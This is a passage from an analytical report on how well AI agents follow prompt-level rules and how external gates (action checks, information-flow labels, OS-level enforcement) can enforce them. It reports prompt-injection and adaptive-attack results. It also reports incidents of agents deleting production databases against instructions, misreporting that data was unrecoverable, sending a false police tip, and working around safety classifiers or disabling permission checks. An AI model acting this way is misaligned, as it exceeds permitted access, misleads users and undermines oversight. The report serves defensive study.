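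A simple filter that searched outgoing text for dollar amounts and words such as "salary" caught 40% of the violations. Wu and Gong then built Sentinel, a program that checks each proposed action against a database of people, documents and restrictions. It classified 93.0% of the runs correctly, with five false alarms and 37 missed violations out of 304. Wu and Gong also wrote the tasks, the database and the checks, and the database contained every relevant fact, so a real company should expect lower accuracy.

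Sentinel caught fewer violations when facts were missing from the database, even though its checks stayed the same. In a version of the test where it initially caught every violation, deleting half of the people and documents at random reduced the share it caught to 51.6% on average. Removing only the labels that recorded whether people and documents were internal or external reduced it to 40%.

### What a better model would fix

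A better model helps when the conversation already contains the evidence needed to tell a forbidden request from a permitted one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests at once. The user had authorised one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, which was to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the threads, the newer GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A newer model and a clearer prompt both helped because the agent could tell from the email addresses who was outside the company.

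Stopping requests written in code also depends partly on capability, since a larger filter can decode a simple cipher. The main model has to decode the request anyway before it can obey, so training it to refuse at that point would stop the attack without a larger filter. Making the main model more capable without improving the filter would help the attacker, who could then use harder codes. Avoiding the trilemma requires no improvement in the model, only a defence that may refuse.

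When a fact is missing, even a better model can only notice the gap and then ask someone or look the fact up. A record of past requests can help. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, users handed over some tasks without saying what was excluded, and a colleague later asked for something outside that scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases with no history, and in 7.0% after seeing one to ten legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell only from 36.2% to 24.5%, so the benefit also depended on how well the model used the evidence. An attacker who can influence the early requests could use the same history to their advantage.

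The retailer can enforce rule (d), on flattery, mainly by using a better model, because the conversation usually contains everything needed to judge the reply. To enforce rule (a), it needs a trustworthy record of approvals, and for rule (b) it needs up-to-date information about who works for the company. Rule (c) can depend on facts that the retailer does not have. For example, a customer who asks how to rewire an oven may claim to be a qualified electrician. Unless the retailer checks licences, the agent should give only advice that would be safe for anyone.

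## How often are prompt-level rules broken in tests and in use?

Experiments measure how often particular models break the rules in an ordinary system prompt, on particular tasks and against particular attackers. The theorems give little information about these rates. Recent models follow a handful of simple rules in most responses when no one is attacking them, but miss some when given dozens. Under attack, the measured failure rate ranges from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the model, the attacker's skill and the number of attempts. Reports from real use seldom give a failure rate, but they show how much damage a broken rule can do.

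### More rules, more lapses

In February 2025, Mu and colleagues tested how many rules a model can follow when nobody is trying to break them. They added between 1 and 20 rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required specific text under a specific condition. They sent messages that triggered the rules and checked the replies with simple programs. The rules did not conflict, and the conversations were short. The pass rates of all the models, including the reasoning models o3 mini and DeepSeek R1, still fell towards zero as the number of rules approached 20.

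Newer models do better, though on a different task. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every list: a word count, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows the share of responses that followed all the rules, based on 160 responses per model at each list length.

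| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen 27B | Qwen 35B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 93.8% | 85.0% | 91.9% | 58.8% | 72.5% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 59.4% | 82.5% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 11.9% | 31.2% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 120 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 80 rules, only four of the 800 responses were perfect, three from Gemini and one from Qwen 27B.

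Some of this decline is arithmetic, because a model that follows each rule with probability p, independently of the others, follows all N rules with probability pᴺ. Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 93.8% of responses, which corresponds to about 99.4% per rule. At that rate, 77% of its responses would be perfect with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The observed figures were 23.8% and zero, so Sonnet 5 probably also followed each rule less reliably as the list grew. Harder rules do not explain the drop, because the five fixed rules, which Eliav considers the harder ones, made up half of the shortest list but only 6% of the list of 80.

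Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had no consistent effect across models. With 160 rules, the move raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Models learn to favour the system prompt when messages conflict, but nothing conflicted in this experiment. No list format was best for every model, although Gemini did much worse at 40 and 80 rules when the list was written as prose or a table.

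A response that breaks one rule out of 80 counts as a failure here, just like one that breaks 40. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) instead measured the share of individual instructions that models followed. They drew up to 20 instructions at random from a pool of 22, such as "use at most 50 words", "mention a year" and "answer in valid JSON". With one instruction, the share was about 96% for all three models tested. With 20, it was 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

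No model could have scored 100% on the longest lists, because some instructions contradict each other. Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 are contradictory, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". A random list of 20 instructions contains about 12 contradictory pairs on average, so the low scores are partly due to these contradictions.

But Anand and Chattaraj also found that about 12% of the compatible pairs failed together significantly more often than their separate failure rates would predict. In one response to eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON but in doing so broke four of the other instructions, without warning that it had dropped them. The retailer could create a similar clash by telling its agent to resolve every complaint in a single message, because rule (a) sometimes requires the agent to wait for a manager. The prompt would not specify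 which instruction takes priority.

Rewriting the prompt can recover some of the loss. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganise each list of instructions once, merging overlapping ones and stating which take priority in a conflict. For lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the share of instructions followed rose by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini, with no clear change for Sonnet. GPT-5-mini still followed only about a third of the instructions in lists of 20.

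Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to express a model's limit as a number of rules. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, got 95% of the replacements right with up to 37 or 38 rules. That limit fell to 18 or 19 when the text contained as many words to replace as possible. These numbers are not safe lengths for a system prompt. If a model followed each of 37 rules 95% of the time, independently, it would follow all of them only 15% of the time. Replacing words is also much easier than deciding whether a refund needs approval.

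Kutomanov also reviews earlier studies that used more realistic prompts. AgentIF took its instructions from real agent applications, and the best model tested followed all the instructions in fewer than 30% of cases. SEQUOR measured compliance over 50-turn conversations and found that accuracy fell by more than 11% for a single rule and by more than 38% when several applied at once. In MMMT-IF, a test with conversations about images, repeating every requirement at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

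The method of checking also affects the result. In a study by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov describes, 65.7% of responses were counted as following all ten instructions when a model judged them, but only 21.3% when a program checked them. A retailer that uses another model to measure compliance may therefore get a figure that is far too high.

The retailer's prompt has only four rules, far fewer than the lists these models failed to follow. Its agent is more likely to break a rule because the conversation is long, another instruction conflicts with the rule, or a customer asks for something the rule forbids than because it has too many rules.

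### When the user asks for something forbidden

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in *AgentPolicyForge* using PolicyGym, a test built at Amazon's AWS AI Labs. PolicyGym uses simulated applications, each with a database and a set of tools, and a program can reset them after every trial. The rules come from ten templates, which cover topics including spending limits, access to other people's records and approval by two people. One of the rules, "Each transfer must not exceed $500", is nearly the same as the retailer's rule (a).

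Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each test request to lead an agent either to break a rule or to stay within it. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the agent, received the request without the rules and proposed a tool call. A program ran the call, and both another program and a model judged whether it broke a rule. People then reviewed the cases. The main test has 535 forbidden and 535 harmless cases, from 187 applications not used to train the filter. Every forbidden case uses a permitted tool, so a list of banned tools would catch none of them.

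Shang and colleagues then gave the agent the same requests with the rules in its prompt. They compared this with a separately trained filter that judged the calls the agent had proposed when its prompt did not include the rules.

| Set-up | Forbidden cases in which a violation went through | Harmless requests refused or blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rules in the prompt, no filter | 98.5% | 0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
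| No rules in the prompt, trained filter | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The first figure is close to 100% by design, because the forbidden cases came from calls that an agent without the rules had proposed. It is a baseline, not an estimate of how often agents misbehave. Adding a few lines of rules to the prompt prevented about 85% of the violations, but the agent still carried out forbidden calls in 79 of the 535 cases and refused 47 harmless requests.

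The results were similar on another 304 cases from groups of applications that were not in the training data. Violations went through in 13.2% of forbidden cases with the rules in the prompt and 7.9% with the filter. But both sets of cases used the same ten templates, so they don't show how either method would handle a new kind of rule.

The requests were also fixed in advance. An attacker who could see the agent's refusals and try again would probably succeed more than 14.8% of the time. But ordinary customers mostly ask for permitted things, so the share of all conversations with a violation could be far lower.

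### What the trained filter added

Shang and colleagues built the filter by training Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, for ten rounds. In each round, an attacking model wrote new requests, and the filter learned from equal numbers of forbidden and permitted calls, including calls it had misjudged. Before this training, the model let violations through in 19.6% of forbidden cases and blocked 3.6% of harmless ones. Training more than halved the rate of missed violations and doubled the rate of blocked harmless cases.

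Claude Haiku 4.5, given instructions but no special training, had the same total error as the trained filter, with slightly more missed violations and fewer false alarms. It let through 10.5% of forbidden cases and blocked 5.2% of harmless ones. PolicyGuard-4B, a smaller filter built for checking policies, blocked only 2.8% of harmless cases but let through 32.5% of forbidden ones.

A deployer could put the rules in the prompt and also add the filter. If the two failed independently, violations would go through in about 1.2% of forbidden cases (14.8% × 8.2%). The true figure would probably be higher, because a request that misleads the agent may also mislead the filter.

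The table counts only outright blocks, but the filter could also flag a call for review. It blocked or flagged 96.8% of the individual violating calls and 5.3% of the permitted ones. A retailer with staff to review the flagged calls could catch more violations than the 8.2% figure suggests.

False alarms accumulate over long tasks. If errors were independent, a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate per call would interrupt 54% of harmless tasks that need 15 calls. Shang and colleagues saw this kind of problem on VIOLA, a set of records from multi-agent systems, averaging about 15 calls each. The trained filter blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 harmless records and still missed violations in 18.75% of the other records.

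Shang and colleagues trained the filter for rules that exist only as text. They point out that a deployer who has a complete program for checking a rule can use that program directly.

### Attackers who study the defence

PolicyGym uses fixed requests, much as most researchers used to test defences with a published list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed how misleading such tests can be. They attacked 12 published defences and adapted their attacks to each one.

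Two of the defences rely on the prompt to resist injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. A third defence, RPO, uses an optimised prompt to resist jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% to 98% of the time.

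Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition in which over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. These attacks were not measurably different in kind from those that worked on undefended models. Defences that relied on training or filters also failed. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

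The 1% figure applies to attackers who reuse known attacks, and the 95% figure to attackers who know the defence and can devote substantial resources to defeating it. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to test whether each defence could hold at all. Their results don't show how many real attackers would make the effort. The paired-email study used a newer model and found a similar jump once the attacker could adapt.

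### Injection rates in 2026

Developers have since trained their models to resist injection, and some now publish the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains some of the most detailed figures. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model until November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade.

One test, from the security company Gray Swan, uses 1,804 attacks selected from submissions to public competitions. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an injection is meant to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or making a payment. The table shows the probability that at least one attempt succeeds.

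| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the wording of the prompt. However, the attacks were not designed against the models in the table. Anthropic excluded models that had been targets in the competitions because attacks tend to work better on the model they were tailored to.

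New attacks can also raise the rate for an existing model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. By September, the test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 had risen to 4.8%.

The largest improvement is in computer use, where an agent operates programs through the screen. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in February 2026, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. For Fable 5.1 in September, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), in two of the 14 scenarios. The tests were probably similar, since 78.6% is 11 out of 14, but the attacker may have changed.

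Agents that write code remain much easier to attack. Anthropic tested them with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios, and made 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan then developed a stronger version. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. The last column shows results with detectors added that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

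| Model (with reasoning enabled) | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. The detectors cut the share of successful attempts by around four fifths for both models, but barely reduced the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The lower success rate therefore gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one success and can keep trying unnoticed.

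When Fable 5.1 receives a request that might involve hacking, a classifier meant to prevent misuse passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harder test, all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the classifier may have diverted the requests most likely to succeed. But deployers still receive the whole system, including the fallback, so the safeguard exposed users to injection in this test.

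Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because real attackers rarely know their target so well and risk detection if they try repeatedly. In another test, of agents that use a web browser, 2.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without extra safeguards. None succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the injection detectors with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. But Anthropic developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test did not measure how well auto mode stops attacks designed to defeat it.

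OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similarly failed rarely when attacks came directly through chat but more often when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI cautions in the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

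Training has therefore greatly reduced the success of known attacks, at least for the best models. Many of the tests also used classifiers and fallback models, so training may not account for all of the reduction. For most coding tasks, an attacker trained on the target scenarios can still find an injection that works.

### Agents that deleted production data

Most reported failures in ordinary use involve no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, a project he described in a series of posts on X. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent had write access to the production database and deleted it. The database held live records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

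The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production databases and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not make changes. Both measures restrict what the agent can do, whereas the code freeze had depended on the agent following an instruction.

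In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, published an account of a similar loss. Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credentials problem. It searched for another way to get access and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, with a single command that took nine seconds.

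The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also permitted deleting the company's data. The volume held both the production database and its most recent backups, so deleting it erased both. PocketOS had a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the lost data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The list shows that the model could restate its rules, but it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, just as it generates any other text.

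In both cases, the agent's permissions allowed it to delete the data, and surviving copies limited the damage. A clearer rule might have prevented the deletion, but it could not have made deletion impossible or reduced the loss once the agent ignored the rule.

### Working around restrictions

Agents also break rules by finding a way past an obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes actions that Claude models took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

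In one of the cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, which limited the harm. According to Fortune, the police objected that detecting and reporting the incident had taken two months. Similar violations could easily go unnoticed for as long, or permanently.

The PocketOS deletion also fits this description, since the agent ran into a credential problem and looked for a way around it. Similarly, the retailer's agent might find the refund tool unavailable and pay the customer through the accounts database. It would be carrying out its assigned task, and no customer would have tried to deceive it.

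### Estimating a rate from real use

An incident shows that a certain kind of agent, with certain access, can break a certain rule. Incidents do not show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agents received similar instructions and obeyed them. Reports are also a skewed sample, since a deleted database is more likely to attract attention than a refund paid without approval, which may never be discovered. The people and companies that report an incident often have an interest in how others see it, as Lemkin, Replit, Crane and Anthropic all did.

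Controlled tests count both successes and failures, but the researchers choose the tasks, the attacks and the permissions. PolicyGym's 14.8% is a share of the forbidden cases only. To estimate the rate for all its customers, a retailer would also need to know how many of them ask for something forbidden and whether they press the agent as hard as in the test.

Anthropic has published one rate for how often a model circumvents restrictions in use. In the company's monitored internal traffic, which includes both ordinary work and evaluations, Fable 5.1 did so in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual model responses). In some cases it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found that these actions served the user's task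 rather than any separate goal of the model.

A low violation rate per completion can mean a much higher rate per task. If a long coding task takes 200 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of a violation, about 2% of such tasks will contain one. The true figure could be lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit on what the monitoring found and one task may contain several violations, or higher, because the monitoring may have missed some.

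The retailer could measure its own violation rate for rule (a) by comparing every refund above $500 in its payment records with the manager's approvals. That count would include refunds nobody complained about. For rule (d), the retailer would need a person or a model to judge a sample of replies, and errors in those judgements would affect the measured rate.

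## Which rules can be enforced outside the model, and how?

A retailer that finds unapproved refunds in its payment records could reword rule (a) in the hope of reducing them, or use an action gate to block them before the money leaves. Amer and colleagues proved that such a gate can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly, but in practice it needs accurate information, a correct translation of the rule into code, and control over every route to the forbidden action. Researchers have built several such gates since 2025 and measured how well they work.

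### A gate for the refund limit

A tool call such as "refund, order 8841, $640" is only text until the application acts on it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that the application is responsible for running the call or not. A gate works at this point:

1. The application passes the proposed call to the gate.
2. The gate looks up the facts that the rule needs.
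3. The gate tests the call against the rule.
4. If the call passes, the application runs the tool. If not, the model receives an error message that gives the reason.

For rule (a), no refund above $500 without a manager's approval, the check could look like this:

```
refund(order, amount):
    total = already_refunded(order) + amount
    if total <= 500: allow
    if approved_total(order) >= total: allow
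    otherwise: block, "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval."
```

The gate reads earlier refunds from the payment records and approvals from a table that managers fill in through their own login and the agent cannot change. A $640 refund with no approval fails. Once a manager has approved $640 for that order, the refund passes, but a further $100 fails because the total would be $740.

If the model fills in an "approved" argument on the refund tool, the gate checks only that the model claimed an approval, so a forged note that fools the model also gets past the gate. The gate built in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's claims. The retailer's gate would have to be stricter, because a customer can also falsely claim that a manager agreed.

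When a fact is missing, the outcome depends on how the rule is written. The code above requires an approval, so it blocks the refund if no approval is on record. A rule that instead blocked refunds marked "rejected" would allow the refund whenever nobody had entered a decision. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the gate itself, saying that agents that must meet regulatory guarantees should stop if the gate stops working.

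### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Many rules, like the refund check that depends on earlier refunds, depend on what an agent has already done. Reading a confidential file may be harmless, and so may sending an email, but an agent that reads the file and then sends an email can leak its contents. An ordinary permission system that allows both actions also allows the leak.

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function of four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has completed, the action it proposes next, and a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action breaks the rule. One of their example policies returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and its earlier steps include no human approval. Another returns a higher probability for an outgoing message if the agent has read more sensitive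 data. A barrier between two departments needs the shared record, because one agent may read restricted data and pass it to another.

In the approval example as written, a single approval permits every external action that follows. If the retailer copied it, a manager's approval of a $510 refund would also allow a $5,000 refund later in the conversation. The code above prevents this by tying each approval to an order and a total.

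The NOMOS gate lets each confirmation count only once. In one test, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the booking tool rejected the agent's call because of a formatting error. The gate then blocked the agent's second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it gave up and transferred the customer to a person.

Kaptein and colleagues combine several policies by multiplying the probabilities of not breaking each one and subtracting the result from 1. If each of ten policies returns a 0.1 probability of violation, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The combined score could therefore block an action that no single policy would have blocked. They acknowledge this problem and note that existing systems return rough severity scores instead of measured probabilities. Most business rules are yes-or-no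 conditions, which largely avoid both difficulties. The paper reports no experiments. It recommends that organisations first run a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked.

### Labels for secrecy and origin

Information-flow control can enforce rule (b), which forbids sending customer records outside the company, without having to recognise a paraphrased or encoded record in the outgoing text. Every piece of data carries a label, and anything the agent derives from that data inherits the label.

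In the version by Costa and colleagues, a label lists who may read the data and marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written it. When the agent combines several pieces of data, only people allowed to read all of them may read the result, and the result is untrusted if any piece was.

Suppose only Ana and the staff may read Ana's customer record, and only Ben and the staff may read Ben's. After reading only Ana's record, the agent may write to Ana but not to a supplier. After reading both records, it may write to neither customer, because only the staff may read both. The gate applies this rule even if the agent's message contains nothing from either record, because it cannot detect which inputs influenced the model's words and so treats all of them as influences.

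The gate then enforces two policies. It lets a message out only if every recipient is allowed to read everything the message could depend on, and it permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the data behind it are trusted. If a supplier's email tells the agent to forward a customer's file to an outside address, the email may still fool the model, but the gate stops the file from leaving.

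Costa and colleagues prove that secret data cannot flow directly to an outsider, but the agent's choice of actions can still reveal something about that data. For example, if the agent sends a standard reminder only to customers with unpaid bills, anyone who can observe the reminders learns who owes money. Preventing this would require blocking nearly every visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

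### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

If an agent that reads email relied on labels alone, one message from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the gate would then block every payment. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

CaMeL comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti and colleagues. One model turns the user's request into a program, and a separate model without tools extracts information from untrusted text. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how CaMeL's interpreter tracks which values depend on which others and checks the policies at each tool call. *SPA* (2026) notes that each value also carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.

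Costa and colleagues built FIDES, in which the main model still chooses one step at a time but receives a variable name in place of each untrusted result. Suppose a user asks for three emails to be summarised and the summary sent to a colleague. The main model fetches the emails but receives only a name for them. It asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise them, then sends the summary to the colleague, again referring to it only by name. Text in the emails cannot change the recipient, because the main model never reads it. An attacker could still corrupt the summary, for instance by making the second model leave it empty.

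Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text, for example when a user wants a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no and show the main model that single bit. A bit is too small to carry an instruction, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text. An attacker who controls the email can still choose which answer the main model gets.

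### What CaMeL and FIDES cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. They found 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its gate off, and none with the gate on. These counts exclude cases the benchmark misjudged. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Set-up | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
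|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with gate | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without gate | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with gate | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent with a gate. It completes about 34 points fewer than an ordinary agent without a gate. Hiding the data accounts for about 24 of those points and the gate for the rest.

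The model often misused the variables, so a better model should recover much of the loss from hiding data. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. A better model will not recover all of the loss from the gate, because many of its blocks are intended. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

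The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used, but a deployer has no list of the fields that attacks will use. FIDES has been an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework since May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the software treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. A retailer that forgot to label its email tool would lose the protection without any error message.

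Yu, Kim and Choi cite a completion rate of 77% for CaMeL in its main configuration, compared with 84% without the defence. Across six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points, and for some models no attack succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences, found by comparing CaMeL with the paper's own formally verified interpreter. That system also had to relax its defences for some kinds of task.

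Several 2026 systems are designed to block less. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the rest. With those labels dropped, a FIDES-style policy still stopped all 34 attack calls, but with so few calls, the true rate of attacks getting through could be as high as about 8%. The estimate can be wrong, so this approach gives up some of the certainty that labels were meant to provide. *APPA* (2026) keeps every label and searches for a permitted way to continue after a block. Other successors extend the labels to new settings. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, GAAP keeps a record across tasks of what an agent has disclosed, and multi-CaMeL keeps instructions and data in separate channels when agents pass work to each other.

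### Actions hidden inside other actions

A gate on tool calls can miss an action that happens inside a permitted one. If a coding agent writes and runs a script that deletes files, the gate receives only a request to run a script. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the gate into the operating system, which handles every file access, program start and network connection, including those made by scripts.

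They first studied the rules developers write for coding agents, and found 1,361 policies in the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. An operating system could check 607 of these (45%), either from a single event, as with "never push to main directly", or from a sequence of events, as with running the tests before committing a change. Another 38% concerned the contents of files, and 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style.

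Calling the 607 rules "enforceable" is an overstatement. An AI agent translated all of them into ActPlane's rule language, but 66% of the resulting clauses only notify the governed agent of a problem. The other 34% block the action or kill the program.

Most of the rules also omit necessary details. For example, "Run the full test suite" does not include the command that runs the tests. Of the policies checkable from files or system events, only 26% specified everything needed, and the rest depended on the project or the current task. ActPlane therefore lets the agent write some of its own rules, because the agent has context about the project. The agent cannot weaken rules that were loaded before it started.

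Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other checks on 38 rules and 190 recorded runs. They counted a run as correct if the agent complied after a violation, or if the run was compliant and continued undisturbed.

| Check | Correct outcomes | Violations not corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs disrupted (of 76) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model judging each call | 48.4% | 70 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on each call | 45.3% | 76 | 28 |
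| FIDES | 48.9% | 73 | 24 |
| ActPlane, error without explanation | 53.7% | 87 | 1 |
| ActPlane, error with explanation | 75.8% | 28 | 18 |

The three checks on tool calls missed almost every violation hidden in a harmless-looking file. FIDES was designed to stop injected instructions rather than to check build scripts, so its score here is weak evidence of how well it performs its usual task.

ActPlane detected about three quarters of the violations whether or not it explained its blocks, but explanations made agents much more likely to comply. Agents complied after 98% of the detections with an explanation and 31% of those without. The explanation could be as short as "run the tests first".

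Most of the remaining errors came from translating the rules. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 disruptions, and rules that were too narrow let violations through. When Zheng and colleagues gave the translating agent the missed cases and let it revise its rules once, detection rose from 77% to 95%. They measured this on the same runs, so the improvement on new cases may be smaller.

Even enforcement by the operating system misses some violations. A rule that blocks the program "git" does not block another program that does the same job. In a separate safety test of 361 tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. The other 28 included harmful messages, harmful file contents and changes made inside an online service.

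Similarly, the operating system can detect that the agent has contacted the payment service, but not whether it requested a refund of $50 or $900. The retailer therefore needs the check on the refund tool to enforce the refund limit. It can use the operating system to make sure the agent has no other connection to the accounts database.

### Turning a written policy into a gate

A programmer can write the check for rule (a) in a few minutes, but a company may have dozens of pages of policy. Before deployment, NOMOS uses a language model to translate such a document into rules the gate can check. The model may choose only from a fixed list of conditions written by people. It translates the document five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear in most of the translations. After that, the gate checks each call in microseconds without using a model.

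Yu, Kim and Choi found that the raw translations were unsafe to use. Of the candidate rules, 37% for a simulated airline and 13% for a simulated shop had defects that would have stopped them from working properly. The shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer at the start of each conversation. The model turned this into a ban on every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. Simple checks on the names of tools and arguments caught this kind of mistake. Without those checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not have functioned.

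A rule can also be enforced correctly but misstate the policy it was translated from. One telephone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule instead banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they should be sent. Yu, Kim and Choi caught the error by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

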